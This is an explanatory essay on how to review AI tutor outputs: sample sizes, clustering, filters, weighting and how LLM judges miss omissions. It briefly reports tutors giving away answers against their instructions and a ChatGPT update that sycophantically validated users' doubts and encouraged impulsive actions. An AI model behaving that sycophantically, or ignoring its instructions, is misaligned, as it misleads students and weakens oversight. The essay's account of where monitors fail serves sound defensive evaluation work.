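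Those were planning assumptions, and a service that assumes a high s without measuring it will make its tutor look safer than its evidence supports. Measuring s is hard when errors are rare. Mohl and colleagues calculate that a usable estimate of sensitivity requires about 100 confirmed examples of the flaw, which means reading around 1,000 transcripts if 10% of them are flawed. At an error rate of 1 in 10,000, finding 100 examples would mean reading a million messages, all carefully enough to catch what ordinary reviewers overlook. A service can avoid this problem by planting as many errors as it needs.

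Researchers who study the harms of drugs face the same difficulty when a trial reports no side effects. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* recommends asking how thoroughly the researchers looked for harm, how many patients they studied, and for how long. A tutoring company that reports finding no serious errors in a sample should be able to answer similar questions. If it gives the number of messages reviewed but no evidence of how often its reviewers catch such errors, an outsider can't work out the upper limit on the error rate.

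### When several messages come from one conversation

Messages in the same conversation are rarely independent. A tutor that misunderstands a student's problem in its second reply will probably still misunderstand it in the third and fourth. A reviewer therefore learns less about the tutor in general from ten messages in one conversation than from ten messages in ten conversations, and treating the messages as independent makes the upper limit on the error rate too low.

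Stevenson (2021), in *Sample Size Estimation in Veterinary Epidemiologic Research*, explains a standard correction. Researchers divide the number of observations by a figure called the design effect, which is

D = 1 + (b − 1) × ρ.

Here b is the number of observations from each group and ρ (rho) is the correlation within a group. When ρ is 0, messages from the same conversation are no more alike than messages from different ones, and when it is 1, the reviewer can infer everything about the rest of a conversation's messages from the first.

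Suppose reviewers read 3,000 messages and find no serious errors, but the messages come from 300 conversations of ten. If the correlation between messages in the same conversation is 0.2, the design effect is 1 + 9 × 0.2, or 2.8, so the 3,000 messages count as about 1,070 independent ones. The upper limit on the serious error rate rises from 0.1% to 0.28%, before any correction for errors that reviewers miss.

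The effect can be much larger when groups are big. Stevenson gives the example of an aid project whose staff want to know how many households still use the cooking stoves they were given. The staff plan to visit all of the roughly 75 households in each village they select, and a pilot study suggests a correlation of 0.2 within villages, which gives a design effect of 15.8. They need to visit 96 villages, or about 7,200 households, when about 450 households picked independently would have been enough. A service that reviewed every message from a few schools could have the same problem, since students in one school often work on the same exercises.

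The correlation for an AI tutor's errors is a guess unless someone has measured it. Stevenson reports that values for diseases that don't spread between individuals typically lie between 0 and 0.05, and that values above 0.4 are uncommon. For the 3,000 messages, a correlation of 0.05 would give a limit of about 0.15%, and 0.4 would give 0.46%. The clean sample contains no errors, so it can't show whether they tend to occur together. The service has to estimate the correlation from earlier reviews or from a more common kind of error, and either estimate may be wrong for the rare one.

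Researchers who can't make the correction can at least say so. In *How User-AI Mistreatment Occurs and Matters in Conversational Systems?* (2026), a human check of 29 items found four cases of mistreatment that automatic detectors had missed (13.8%, with a 95% interval of 5.5% to 30.6%). But all 29 items came from a few blocks of the data, and the researchers warn that the interval is only nominal, so the true uncertainty is probably wider.

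The chance of catching an error also depends on how errors cluster. Suppose the ten errors in the worked case occur in two conversations, five in each. Perfect reviewers who read a random 1% of conversations in full have a 2% chance of catching any error, compared with 9.6% if they read a random 1% of individual messages. The average number of errors caught is the same under both methods, because reviewers who pick an affected conversation find all five of its errors. But sampling individual messages is better for a service that wants to learn of a problem early.

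Reviewers can get most of the benefit of both by drawing one message from each of 3,000 conversations, reading as much of the surrounding conversation as they need to judge it, and counting only that message. This takes more time than reading 300 conversations from start to finish, but the 3,000 judgements are much closer to independent.

### The number read and the share read

The upper limit given by the rule of three depends on how many messages reviewers read, not how many the tutor sent. If reviewers find no serious errors in a random sample of 3,000, the upper limit is 0.1% whether the tutor sent 100,000 messages or 10 million. The total made just as little difference to the sample size that Tompkins and colleagues needed for a common fault.

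This holds as long as the sample is a small part of the whole. *Missing data as data* gives the example that reports of no burglaries from 99% of a city's residents are much stronger evidence that there were none than the same reports from 10%. In the worked case, perfect reviewers who read half of the 100,000 messages and found no errors could rule out five or more errors in that week's messages, while the rule of three would give an upper limit of six. Few services that send this many messages can read half of them.

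If the error rate stays the same, the chance of catching at least one error depends mainly on the number of messages read. Suppose two services each read 3,000 messages, and both make a serious error in 1 of every 10,000 they send. The first sends 100,000 messages and makes ten serious errors, and the second sends 10 million and makes 1,000. Perfect reviewers have about a 26% chance of catching at least one error at either service, because the second reads a much smaller share of its messages but has proportionally more errors to find. For the same reason, epiR's *Surveillance system sensitivity assuming representative sampling*, a tool for animal-health researchers, can calculate the chance of detecting a disease without using the total number of animals. If 300 animals are tested, the infection rate is 1% and the test has 95% sensitivity, that chance is 94.3%.

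The share of outputs reviewed determines what fraction of the errors reviewers catch. On average, perfect reviewers would catch 3% of the serious errors at the first service and 0.03% at the second. The first service would miss about ten serious errors, and the second would miss nearly all of its 1,000.

Better statistical methods can reduce the number of answers people need to read to estimate an error rate. Angell and colleagues altered language models to make harmful answers more likely, then corrected mathematically for the alteration. This let them estimate probabilities of around 1 in 10,000 from 500 answers. A developer could use such a method to learn how often a tutor is likely to fail on a given question, but it would not find the students who had already received a harmful reply. The chance that a reviewer ever reads the tutor's answer to the child who was afraid of being hit is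 3% at the first service and 3 in 10,000 at the second.

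## Which errors does a random sample miss?

Even perfect reviewers of a random sample of messages can miss serious errors that affect only a small group of students, harm that builds up over many messages, and harm that isn't visible in the text. They also can't catch faults that begin after they draw the sample. A larger random sample helps reviewers find errors that affect small groups, but it helps much less with the other three problems.

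### Errors in a small group

Suppose a tutor sends 100,000 messages a week, 500 of them (0.5%) in Telugu, and a fault causes serious errors in one in five of the Telugu messages, or 100 a week. A random 1% sample contains about five Telugu messages and, on average, one of the errors, but in 37% of weeks it misses all 100.

If none of the 1,000 messages contains an error, the upper limit on the error rate is 0.3% for the whole service but 45% for Telugu, because only five of the messages are in Telugu.

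The service can fix this by sampling each language separately. If reviewers set aside 100 of their 1,000 messages for Telugu, they will see about 20 errors and are very unlikely to miss the fault. This barely affects the check on other languages, because finding no errors in 900 messages puts the upper limit on the error rate at 0.33%, instead of 0.3% for 1,000 messages. Reviewers then have to weight the results by each language's share of traffic. Twenty errors in 1,000 messages looks like a rate of 2%, but a 20% error rate in 0.5% of the traffic adds only 0.1 percentage points to the overall rate.

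Language models perform unevenly across languages. In *Multilingual Performance Biases of Large Language Models in Education* (2025), Gupta, Pal Chowdhury and colleagues tested popular models on three teaching tasks: identifying a student's misconception, choosing feedback and tutoring. The average score was 70.9% in English, 63.1% in Hindi and 49.7% in Telugu. Some of the gap may come from the researchers' use of machine translation, and two weak models account for much of the low Telugu score. The models are also old now, so a service has to measure its own tutor in each language.

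Sorting students by language may not be enough, because some use several. *Beyond Bilingual* (2026) describes students in Curaçao and Aruba who talked with a chatbot that opened in English. Spanish and Papiamentu, a local creole, made up 15% of messages when students discussed university and 24% when they moved on to the islands' cooking and customs. A service that sorted these conversations by their first message would have put many of the later messages in the wrong group.

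Errors can also cluster by topic. In *Can we trust LLMs as a tutor for our students?* (2025), 70 students took a mock statistics exam, and 167 of the 2,389 pieces of feedback from a language model (7%) contained errors. Feedback on 13 of the 38 tasks had no errors, so the error rate across the other 25 was above 7%. A service that logs the task with each message can sample a fixed number of messages from each task.

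Sampling by group works only for groups that somebody has thought to define. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* describes a fault in August 2025 that sent some requests for one of its Claude models to the wrong servers. At first it affected 0.8% of requests. Follow-up messages tended to go to the same server, so some users were affected much more than others. Sorting messages by language or topic would not have separated those users from the rest. Anthropic's own tests missed the problem, and users' complaints helped engineers find it. Logging the server and software version with each tutor message would at least let reviewers look for such a pattern later.

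### Harm that builds up during a conversation

A tutor can harm a student through a series of messages that each look acceptable. SafeTutors, a benchmark Hazra and colleagues published in March 2026, compares how tutors behave in single exchanges and in longer conversations. It covers 11 kinds of harm in mathematics, physics and chemistry.

The researchers took about 500 problems per subject from existing collections and turned them into 3,135 single messages that invite bad teaching. Some messages, for instance, demand a shortcut. They also created 2,820 conversations of five to eight turns, in which a student starts with a legitimate problem and gradually pushes harder. Eleven language models acted as tutors. Three other models judged the replies by majority vote, and two doctoral students with teaching experience checked a sample.

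On average, harm was about 6 percentage points more common in conversations than in single exchanges in physics and chemistry, and 11 points more common in mathematics. Of the 11 kinds of harm, the largest rise was in those involving the student's relationship with the tutor, including excessive trust, loss of independence and emotional attachment, which rose from 17.7% to 77.8%. Harm from false or misleading information fell from 60.5% to 11.9%, perhaps because the earlier messages gave the models more facts.

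These rates don't apply to ordinary students, because the researchers designed the prompts to provoke failures. The conversations also put more pressure on the tutor than the single messages did, so the rise may not be due to length alone. The benchmark didn't test whether someone who reads one message from a bad conversation would notice the harm. That seems unlikely for some kinds of harm, such as when a tutor offers eight times in a row to do a step for the student, since a single offer is reasonable.

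To find this kind of harm, reviewers have to sample whole conversations and judge each one as a unit. They may also need to include more long conversations than a random sample would. In *Helping people when they need it most*, OpenAI acknowledges that ChatGPT's safeguards can become less reliable as a conversation grows. The chatbot may correctly suggest a suicide hotline at first but respond less safely many messages later. If 1% of a tutor's conversations run past 50 messages, a random sample of 300 conversations will contain about three that long. To get more, the service can sample by length, just as it can by language.

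Even a whole conversation may not give a reviewer enough context to spot an error. For example, a student might mention on Monday that she is dreading the holidays at home, then ask on Thursday, in a new conversation, how many nights in a hostel she could afford with £90. The second conversation looks like ordinary arithmetic to a reviewer who hasn't read the first.

OpenAI's *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (2026) describes the same problem and a partial remedy. A model writes short notes about earlier signs of serious danger, and ChatGPT uses the notes for a limited time in later conversations. In OpenAI's tests of difficult cases spread over several conversations, safe responses improved by 39% for suicide and self-harm and by 52% for harm to others. A tutoring service could show its reviewers similar notes, or the student's previous conversations,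 if its privacy rules allow.

### Dependence that grows over weeks

A student can come to depend on a tutor even when every message it sends is correct and polite. Some evidence suggests that the order of a student's requests reveals more than their number. *Changes in Help-Seeking Strategies Predict unaided Performance during AI-based Mathematical Learning* (Abdelghani, Kaiser and Murayama, 2026) studied 112 German students aged 14 and 15 who used a language model during a mathematics lesson. As the lesson went on, the students asked less for explanations and methods and more for answers or confirmation.

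In one study, students whose requests focused more on understanding as the lesson went on scored higher on a later test without AI. The overall mix of a student's requests did not help to predict the score. The study doesn't show that the change during the lesson caused the higher scores. A reviewer who reads only one message per student would miss this change.

Other experiments have found harm that no review of messages would find, because it appeared in students' own work after the AI was gone. In one from *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (2026), 168 people worked on reading comprehension problems, some of them with AI. After the researchers removed the AI, the people who had used it solved 76% of the remaining problems, compared with 89% for those who had worked without it throughout, and they skipped more problems. *Faster Completion, Less Learning*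 (Rismanchian, Uzun and colleagues, 2026) cites a trial with about 1,000 students in which unrestricted access to GPT-4 raised scores in mathematics practice by 48% and lowered scores in a later exam without AI by 17%.

A random sample of messages is poorly suited to tracking a student over time. Suppose a student receives 20 messages a week for a 12-week term. A 1% sample would contain two or three of the 240. The chance that it includes at least one from the first two weeks and at least one from the last two weeks is about 11%, and even then two messages would be poor evidence of a trend.

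Counting messages can also understate how many people a problem affects. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) estimates that 0.15% of the people who use ChatGPT in a given week show signs of heightened emotional attachment to it, compared with 0.03% of messages.

A service can instead choose students at random and read every message they exchanged with the tutor during the term. This takes a lot of reading for each student. Assuming ten messages per conversation, the table shows what reviewers learn from 12,000 clean messages, which is a term's work at 1,000 a week.

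| What reviewers select at random | Number selected | Upper limit if they find no harm |
|---|---|---|
| Single messages, each from a different conversation | 12,000 | 0.025% of messages |
| Whole conversations | 1,200 | 0.25% of conversations |
| Students, followed for 12 weeks | 50 | 5.8% of students |

A random sample of fifty students is enough to show that a third of students have stopped attempting problems, but not to find a rare case of emotional attachment. Software can count some signs of dependence for every student. *From Co-Design to Metacognitive Laziness* (2025), a study of an AI assistant in vocational education, found that 126 of 1,674 student messages (7.5%) appeared to be copied straight from assignments or exam papers. A rise in such messages from one student would be a reason to look at that student's work, though pasting in a question is often a sensible way to ask for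 help. A short test without the tutor would be better evidence of dependence.

### Harm that the text does not show

Suppose a tutor explains the median perfectly and the student replies "ok thanks", then gets the next question wrong. A reviewer who sees only the explanation will count it as a success.

In *The Missing Evaluation Axis*, Niousha, Smith and colleagues (2026) argue that AI tutors must also be judged by what students do after receiving feedback. They studied 10,235 code submissions from an introductory programming course at the University of California, Berkeley. Whenever a student's program failed a test, an AI tutor wrote feedback, and the student could revise and resubmit the program. The course used GPT-4 in autumn 2024 and again in autumn 2025 with new instructions, which told the model to identify the student's likely misconception first.

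The researchers kept every submission a student made on a problem, so they could compare the program before and after each piece of feedback. An LLM judge scored the teaching quality of the feedback. It also estimated which sentences had influenced the next revision and whether the student had applied them correctly.

The two tutors looked similar when judged by their text alone. For example, both offered correct and relevant guidance in about 89% to 90% of messages. The students' revisions differed more. Depending on the assignment, students acted on 64% to 74% of the older tutor's sentences and 81% to 86% of the newer one's. On the first assignment, they correctly applied 26% of the advice they used from the older tutor and 56% of the advice they used from the newer one. That advantage disappeared on later assignments, and the older tutor did slightly better on the fourth.

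How students respond to advice can also be a misleading measure of its quality. When the older tutor gave away the answer, students correctly applied 68% of the advice they used, compared with 51% when it didn't. For the newer tutor, the figures were 79% and 53%. Niousha and colleagues think the students were copying. A service that judged its tutor only by successful revisions would therefore rate it higher for giving answers away.

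The comparison is limited because different students took the course each year, the judge could only infer why a student changed a line, and nobody measured what the students had learned. The researchers report that students' behaviour was more strongly associated with their helpfulness ratings than teaching quality was, but neither predicted the ratings well, and the two performed about equally when used separately. The study is still a good reason to log the next attempt alongside the message. *RelianceScope* (2026) goes further, combining chat logs from a web programming course with records of what students edited and copied.

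Even reviewers who read every message from a tutor would not see what students do with other AI tools. Rismanchian and colleagues examined ten years of data from ALEKS, a mathematics platform. In the eleven quarters after ChatGPT appeared, the time college students spent on word problems fell by 27% relative to graph problems, which are harder to paste into a chatbot. In supervised tests, the odds of a correct answer on word problems fell by 25% relative to graph problems, though this estimate is very uncertain (2% to 44%). The researchers did not observe chatbot use directly, but response times dropped only in unsupervised tests, which is hard to explain without it.

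Sometimes the service doesn't keep the evidence a reviewer would need, such as the photographed worksheets that students show Khanmigo. Models sometimes misread images. *A Dialogue-Based Framework for Correcting Multimodal Errors in AI-Assisted STEM Education* (2026) reports 17 such errors in science and mathematics problems, all of which a structured follow-up dialogue corrected. If a tutor reads a 5 as a 6 and then calculates correctly, a reviewer without the image will see no error in the log.

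Reviewing voice sessions from transcripts causes similar problems. A transcript may turn "fifteen" into "fifty" and leave out the long silence before a student says she understands. Reviewers can listen to the recording if the service keeps one, as Third Space Learning does. It is harder for them to find out what happened in the student's classroom. A tutor may teach a valid method for long division that contradicts the one the teacher showed that morning, and only the teacher would know.

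Where privacy rules permit, a service could keep images and audio for a small random share of conversations until the review is finished. Reviewers also need the option to mark a message as impossible to judge. If they can't judge 100 of 1,000 messages because the worksheet images are missing, finding no errors in the other 900 is not evidence of how well the tutor reads worksheets.

### Samples that go out of date

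A clean sample describes the tutor and the students at the time the messages were sent, and both can change. People may start using a tutor in ways nobody tried before its release. In *Misalignment Between Educators' Testing and End Users' Behavior*, Xiao, Wang and colleagues (2026) compared how educators tested chatbots with how end users behaved. They analysed more than 17,000 messages from 214 chatbots that 87 educators in higher education had built during an online course. Thirty-six reached real users, all of them adults.

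The researchers listed the kinds of request that each chatbot received from users and checked whether its builder had tried them. The builders had tried 91% of the routine kinds but only 6 of the 23 adversarial kinds (26%), such as attempts to extract an answer or get an essay written. Giving away answers made up 38% of the failures with real users and 4% of those in the builders' own tests. In 92% of the cases where a chatbot gave a user the answer, its instructions already prohibited this.

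A builder who had read a random sample of the test conversations would have concluded that giving away answers was a minor problem. More testing of the same kind might not have helped. Chatbots with more test conversations did not fail less often, although 36 chatbots are too few to be sure. Reviewers therefore have to keep sampling real use, and developers can then add the new kinds of request to their tests.

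The tutor changes whenever its developers edit the instructions or switch to another model. At Berkeley, about 6% of messages revealed an answer under the older instructions and under 0.4% did under the newer ones, with the same model. Changes can also make a tool worse. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* describes an instruction to keep responses short, which the company added to its programming tool on 16 April 2026 after several weeks of internal tests had found no problem. A broader set of tests then showed a 3% drop in performance, and Anthropic removed the instruction four days after the release.

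An update can also be released and withdrawn before a weekly review begins. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes an update that made ChatGPT so agreeable that it validated users' doubts and encouraged impulsive actions. OpenAI finished releasing it on a Friday and began to withdraw it the following Monday. Results from automated tests and a small user trial had looked good, though some expert testers had felt that something was slightly off. Reviewers who read each week's messages on the next Monday would not have seen an affected message until the day the withdrawal began.

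The upper limit on the error rate should be based only on messages from the current version of the tutor. If reviewers have read 1,000 messages a week for ten weeks without finding a serious error, the limit is 0.03%. But if the developers changed the tutor's instructions two weeks ago, only 2,000 of those messages came from the current version, and the limit is 0.15%. A service that changes its tutor every two weeks can never get the limit below 0.15% by reading 1,000 messages a week. The older messages are still useful evidence, because a small edit probably leaves most behaviour unchanged, but the formula can't measure how much behaviour stayed the same.

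To apply this rule, a service has to record which model and instructions produced each message. Playlab, the platform in the study by Xiao and colleagues, keeps no accessible history of changes to a chatbot's instructions. Its links are also anonymous, so nobody can tell whether two conversations came from the same person or follow a student over time.

Reviewers can read more messages than usual just after a change. Developers can also release a new version to a small share of students first, so reviewers can compare messages from both versions in the same week. A tutoring company that rents its model from another firm may not know when something has changed. In 2025, for example, some servers mishandled Claude requests without any announced update. The company would have some chance of noticing if it put the same set of student questions to the tutor every day and compared the answers.

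## Can review be aimed at the outputs most likely to be wrong?

Yes, and targeting review this way can multiply the number of serious errors reviewers catch without giving them more to read. Suppose an AI tutor has 100,000 conversations in a month, and 50 of them are harmful. A filter (software that marks suspect conversations) flags 2,000, including 40 of the harmful ones. Reviewers read all 2,000 and catch half of those 40 (s = 0.5), or 20. If they instead read 2,000 conversations chosen at random, they would see one harmful conversation on average and have an even chance of noticing it.

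Only one in 50 of the conversations this filter flags is harmful, but the filter is still useful because the rate among all conversations is one in 2,000. The filter flags 80% of harmful conversations and reviewers recognize half of those, so together they catch 40%. Better reviewers could raise that to 80% at most, because they never see the 20% that the filter misses.

Most filters give each conversation a risk score and flag those above a threshold, as Khanmigo's does for signs of danger. People usually supply the examples of what counts as risky. According to HumanSignal, which supplied the labellers for Khan Academy's in-house filter, three educators or childcare professionals labelled each message. A service can also use an LLM judge as the filter, read more of the kinds of conversation where errors are common, or follow up on reports from students.

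### What the filter misses

In the example, ten harmful conversations remain among the 98,000 that the filter didn't flag. The service doesn't know this, and its reviewers read a random 300 of the 98,000 and find nothing wrong. By the rule of three, up to about 1% of the unflagged conversations, or 980, could still be harmful. If the reviewers notice only half of the harmful conversations they read, that limit doubles to about 1,960. Even with perfect reviewers, the check can't distinguish a filter that flags 40 of 50 harmful conversations from one that flags 40 of 1,020.

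The random check of 300 unflagged conversations had only a 3% chance of including any of the ten harmful ones the filter missed. If somebody switched the filter off by mistake, all 50 harmful conversations would go unflagged, and a random sample of 300 would still have only a 14% chance of including at least one. To rule out more than ten harmful conversations among the 98,000 unflagged ones, perfect reviewers would have to read nearly a quarter of the 98,000 and find none.

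A check of 300 unflagged conversations is much better at finding common errors that the filter wasn't designed to catch. If 4% of all unflagged conversations contain a false statement about mathematics, the 300 will include about 12 of them. A filter for one kind of fault can easily miss another. In *Beyond Final Answers* (Gupta, Reddig and colleagues, 2025), two reviewers judged 150 mathematics tutoring dialogues with older ChatGPT models. On average, they rated 90% of the dialogues as high-quality teaching but only 56.6% as entirely correct. At least a third of the dialogues therefore combined good teaching with a mistake, and a filter that looks for poor teaching would probably miss them.

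For rare dangers, a service can test the filter with planted cases. If staff write 100 conversations in which a child hints at abuse and the filter flags 80, it probably flags between 71% and 87% of conversations like those. This takes far less work than reading a quarter of the traffic. But the test covers only the hints the staff thought of, and real children may express themselves less clearly.

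Reviewers can also read more of the conversations that scored just below the threshold. Suppose eight of the ten missed conversations are among the 3,000 with the next-highest scores. A random 300 of those 3,000 would contain 0.8 harmful conversations on average, compared with 0.03 in a random 300 of all the unflagged conversations. This wouldn't help find a harmful conversation that the filter scored as perfectly safe, so reviewers still have to read some conversations picked at random from all the unflagged ones.

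### Estimating the error rate from an uneven sample

If reviewers read a larger share of flagged conversations than of the rest, a service can't estimate its overall error rate by dividing the errors found by the conversations read. Suppose a tutor has 1,000 conversations and a filter flags 100. Reviewers read a random half of the flagged conversations and a random 5% of the others. They find 11 errors in the 95 conversations they read, an apparent error rate of 11.6%.

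Weighting each conversation by one over its chance of selection corrects for the uneven sampling. Each flagged conversation had a one-in-two chance of being selected and each unflagged one had a one-in-twenty chance, so an error found in a flagged conversation counts as 2 and an error found in an unflagged one counts as 20.

| | Conversations | Read | Weight | Errors found | Estimated errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
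| Flagged | 100 | 50 | 2 | 10 | 20 |
| Unflagged | 900 | 45 | 20 | 1 | 20 |
| All | 1,000 | 95 | | 11 | 40 |

The estimated error rate is 40 in 1,000, or 4%. An error in an unflagged conversation appears in only one sample in twenty but counts as 20 when it does, so it counts as one on average. Each error in the flagged set also counts as one on average. The estimate is therefore unbiased, meaning it would be right on average if the service repeated the sampling many times.

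Weighting works only if every conversation has a known, nonzero chance of being selected. If reviewers read only flagged conversations, weighting can't account for the unflagged ones. It also doesn't correct for errors that reviewers miss or for sound messages that they mark as wrong.

An unbiased estimate can still be far off in any one month. In the table, a single error contributes half of the total. If the 45 unflagged conversations had contained no errors, the estimate would be 2%, and with two errors it would be 6%. The problem is much worse for rare errors. In the example with 100,000 conversations, each of the 300 unflagged ones that reviewers read has a weight of about 327. With perfect reviewers, the service would estimate 40 harmful conversations in 97% of months and at least 367 in the others. The average is 50, which is correct, but a manager who saw 367 one month would reasonably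 think something had gone badly wrong.

The best way to divide the reading between topics or languages depends on the purpose. Suppose 10,000 of the 100,000 conversations are about statistics, and 4% of those contain an error, compared with 0.1% of the other 90,000. Reviewers have time to read 1,000 conversations. To catch as many errors as possible, they should read only statistics conversations, which would contain about 40 errors, compared with about five in a random sample of the same size.

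To estimate the overall error rate as precisely as possible, they should give each group a share of the reading in proportion to

N × √(p(1 − p)),

where N is the number of conversations in the group and p is its error rate. Here that means about 410 conversations on statistics and 590 on everything else. With the right weights, the result is as precise as a simple random sample of about 2,100. The reviewers would also see about 17 errors, so the compromise is not a bad one for catching them.

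But the service has to take the two error rates from earlier reviews. If it reviews only the tutor's statistics outputs, it won't find out when the tutor starts making mistakes in geometry.

### A risk score in breast screening

A Swedish trial tested using an AI risk score to decide how many radiologists should read each mammogram (an X-ray of the breast). Gommers, Hernström and colleagues published the main result in *The Lancet* in January 2026, in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity*. Between April 2021 and December 2022, the researchers randomly assigned 105,934 women at four screening sites to two groups. In the control group, two radiologists read each mammogram, which is the European standard. In the other group, an AI system first scored each mammogram from 1 to 10 for risk of cancer. Two radiologists read those that scored 10, and one read the rest.

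The data on cancers found at screening and on workload come from *Screening performance and characteristics of breast cancer* (Hernström, Josefsson and colleagues, 2025), an earlier analysis of the same trial.

| | Reading by risk score | Two readers for all |
|---|---|---|
| Women in the analysis | 53,043 | 52,872 |
| Readings by radiologists | 61,248 | 109,692 |
| Cancers found at screening | 338 | 262 |
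| False alarms | 772 | 765 |
| Cancers diagnosed between screenings, per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Sensitivity | 80.5% | 73.8% |

With the risk score, radiologists did 44% fewer readings and found 29% more cancers, or 5.5 cancers per 1,000 readings against 2.4 in the control group. The trial's main purpose was to check that the new method was not meaningfully worse on cancers diagnosed between screenings, and it showed this. The difference between the groups on that measure could be due to chance.

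Besides allocating the readings, the AI system showed radiologists its score for each examination. For scores of 8 and above, they could also display marks on suspicious areas after a first look without them. The researchers wanted the scores to influence how readers judged each case, so the trial can't show how many of the extra cancers were found because of the allocation and how many because of the scores and marks. Only 7.2% of the examinations got a second reader because of a score of 10, so the second readings alone probably don't explain the gain.

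The radiologists also had to reject many of the system's warnings. They were told to call back every woman whose examination was in the highest-risk group, about 1% of all examinations, unless the finding was an obvious false alarm. They called back only 38.9% of the women in that group. A school counselor who reads a tutor's flagged conversations would need similar confidence to reject flags, since most of them will be wrong too.

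In the Swedish trial, a radiologist looked at every examination, including those with a score of 1. If a tutoring service reviews only flagged conversations, nobody reads the rest. The trial is therefore good evidence for using a score to allocate extra reading, but weaker evidence for using one to decide which conversations to leave unread.

Screening programmes can also learn what they missed, because a woman whose cancer appears between screenings goes to a doctor. *Artificial intelligence in BreastScreen Norway* applied an AI system to past mammograms, including those of 1,254 women with breast cancer. Of the cancers that radiologists had found at screening, 92.7% got the top risk score of 10. Of the 305 that appeared between screenings, only 40.0% did, and 23 got the lowest score. Some of these cancers may have grown quickly after the screening, so 40.0% may understate how well the system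 detects cancer. But 92.7% overstates it, because it counts only the cancers that radiologists had already found. A tutoring service that tests its filter on harmful conversations from past reviews will overstate the filter's performance in the same way, especially if the filter chose what the reviewers read.

### LLM judges and missing content

An LLM judge can look for faults that a danger filter does not check for, as Khan Academy's does in mathematics, but it also makes mistakes. When Gupta and colleagues used GPT-4 to compare answers with correct ones, it marked 25 wrongly, in some cases because one answer was written as 2/4 and the other as 0.5. Reviewers can quickly clear false alarms like these. Errors that the judge passes are a bigger problem, and an August 2026 study of clinical notes suggests that judges are especially bad at detecting omissions.

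In *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence*, Fox, Markham and colleagues (2026) tested LLM judges that check notes written by AI scribes, which listen to a medical consultation and draft the doctor's record. The judge reads the transcript and the note and looks for problems. The researchers made 500 pairs, each with a complete note and a flawed copy. In 298 pairs, the flawed copy left out a fact from the consultation, such as an allergy. In the other 202, it contained something false or altered.

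The researchers first measured how often a judge scored a flawed note below the complete version, counting ties as half, so guessing would give 50%. The eight simple judge designs they tried were right 79% to 94% of the time when the flaw was an addition or alteration, but only 50% to 63% of the time when it was an omission.

In a real service, the judge must assess each note without a complete version to compare it with. The best scoring design flagged 8.3% of the notes with an omission and 6.5% of the complete ones, a difference that could be due to chance. Two yes-or-no designs flagged over 40% of the notes with omissions, but also about 32% of the complete ones.

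Fox and colleagues tried five kinds of remedy:

- telling the judge to check for completeness as well as accuracy
- asking for a score instead of yes or no
- asking eight times and combining the answers
- rewording the instructions
- letting a program rewrite the instructions automatically

None of the changes made the judges usable, which the researchers define as catching clearly more than chance with at most 10% false alarms. Most of the changes made a judge flag more of both the incomplete and the complete notes, or fewer of both. The most successful rewording explicitly told one judge to report omissions. Its catches rose from 13% to 26% with no increase in false alarms, but it was already wrongly flagging 12% of complete notes.

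The researchers say the judge had trouble detecting omissions because an omission leaves no text to point at. Detection improved when they replaced the open search for omissions with checks for specific facts. A model first listed the important facts in the transcript without seeing the note. It then checked the note for each fact, and the system flagged the note if a critical one was absent. This caught 24.6% of the notes with omissions, at a false-alarm rate of 2.7%. A cheaper version put all of these steps in a single instruction and gave the model more room to reason. It caught 36.9%, at a false-alarm rate of 6.2%. For omissions that the researchers graded as critical, the first method caught 40% and the cheaper one caught 59%.

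Both methods almost always failed when the missing fact also appeared somewhere else in the note. They also raised many more false alarms on real notes from commercial scribes (22% and 44%), so a service would have to set thresholds using its own data. The main results come from one family of models with no extra time to reason. A judge from a second family did better on single notes, flagging about 20% of those with omissions with a false alarm rate of at most 3.6%, but it too was much better at finding additions than omissions.

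Another test with planted errors had a similar result. Litvak (2026), in *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, planted 100 errors in ten psychology papers and gave the papers to several AI systems. The best system caught 71, and together the systems caught 93. The seven they all missed were omissions. Combining judges from different developers may therefore be a good way to find more errors, but Litvak did not measure false alarms, and the best system made 512 comments on the ten papers.

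Neither study looked at tutoring, but the student who wrote that someone would hit him again illustrates the likely problem. The tutor's reply about common denominators was correct and polite, so a judge checking it for mistakes would find none. Asking the judge whether anything was missing might not help much.

The method that worked for clinical notes suggests a different check. A model would read only the student's messages and list every remark that could be a sign of danger. For each remark, it would check whether the tutor had directed the student to a person who could help. Checking whether the service alerted the school doesn't require a judge, only a search of the alert log for that conversation. Listing the remarks is probably the hardest part, since the model may miss a vague one about not wanting to go home. If the method did only as well here as it did on critical omissions in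 clinical notes, it would miss four to six cases in ten, so a service couldn't rely on it alone to protect children.

The same approach could be used for ordinary teaching. *EduWild* (2026), a study of chatbots that teachers set up, lists failures such as explaining a proof in full without first asking what the student has tried. A judge can answer "Did the tutor ask to see the student's attempt before explaining?" much more easily than "Was anything missing?"

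### What students report

Students don't notice most of an AI tutor's mistakes, although they see every message and could in principle report anything that filters and reviewers miss. In *Can Learners Navigate Imperfect Generative Pedagogical Chatbots?* (2025), Li, Song and colleagues built a statistics chatbot that made planned factual errors. According to Stevens News' *Can Generative Chatbots that Err be Trusted Teachers?* (2025), a university press release about the study, the 177 college students and adult learners who took part had only about a 15% chance of reporting an error, even though they had an online textbook, a search engine, a report button under every answer, and a small payment for reporting problems.

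The errors also hurt participants' performance. Those who encountered them got 25% to 30% of the related practice problems right, compared with 60% to 66% for those whose chatbot made no errors. Some participants checked an answer only if it conflicted with what they already knew, which doesn't work well for beginners.

A 15% reporting rate is still useful, because reviewers read nothing until a report arrives. If 50 of 100,000 conversations contained a false statement, students would report seven or eight of them, while a random sample of 2,000 would include only about one. Reports are best at finding faults that repeat. If the same wrong rule reached 20 students and each had an independent 15% chance of reporting it, the chance of at least one report would be 96%. The real chance is probably lower, because an explanation that convinces one student is likely to convince the others. Students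 may also report less if they aren't paid to.

Students do better when they know that there are mistakes to find. *VArsity* (2025) describes 30 power engineering students who analysed a ChatGPT solution with three errors. Eleven found all three and seven found none. On average, they found 56% of the errors, which is still not enough to replace an expert.

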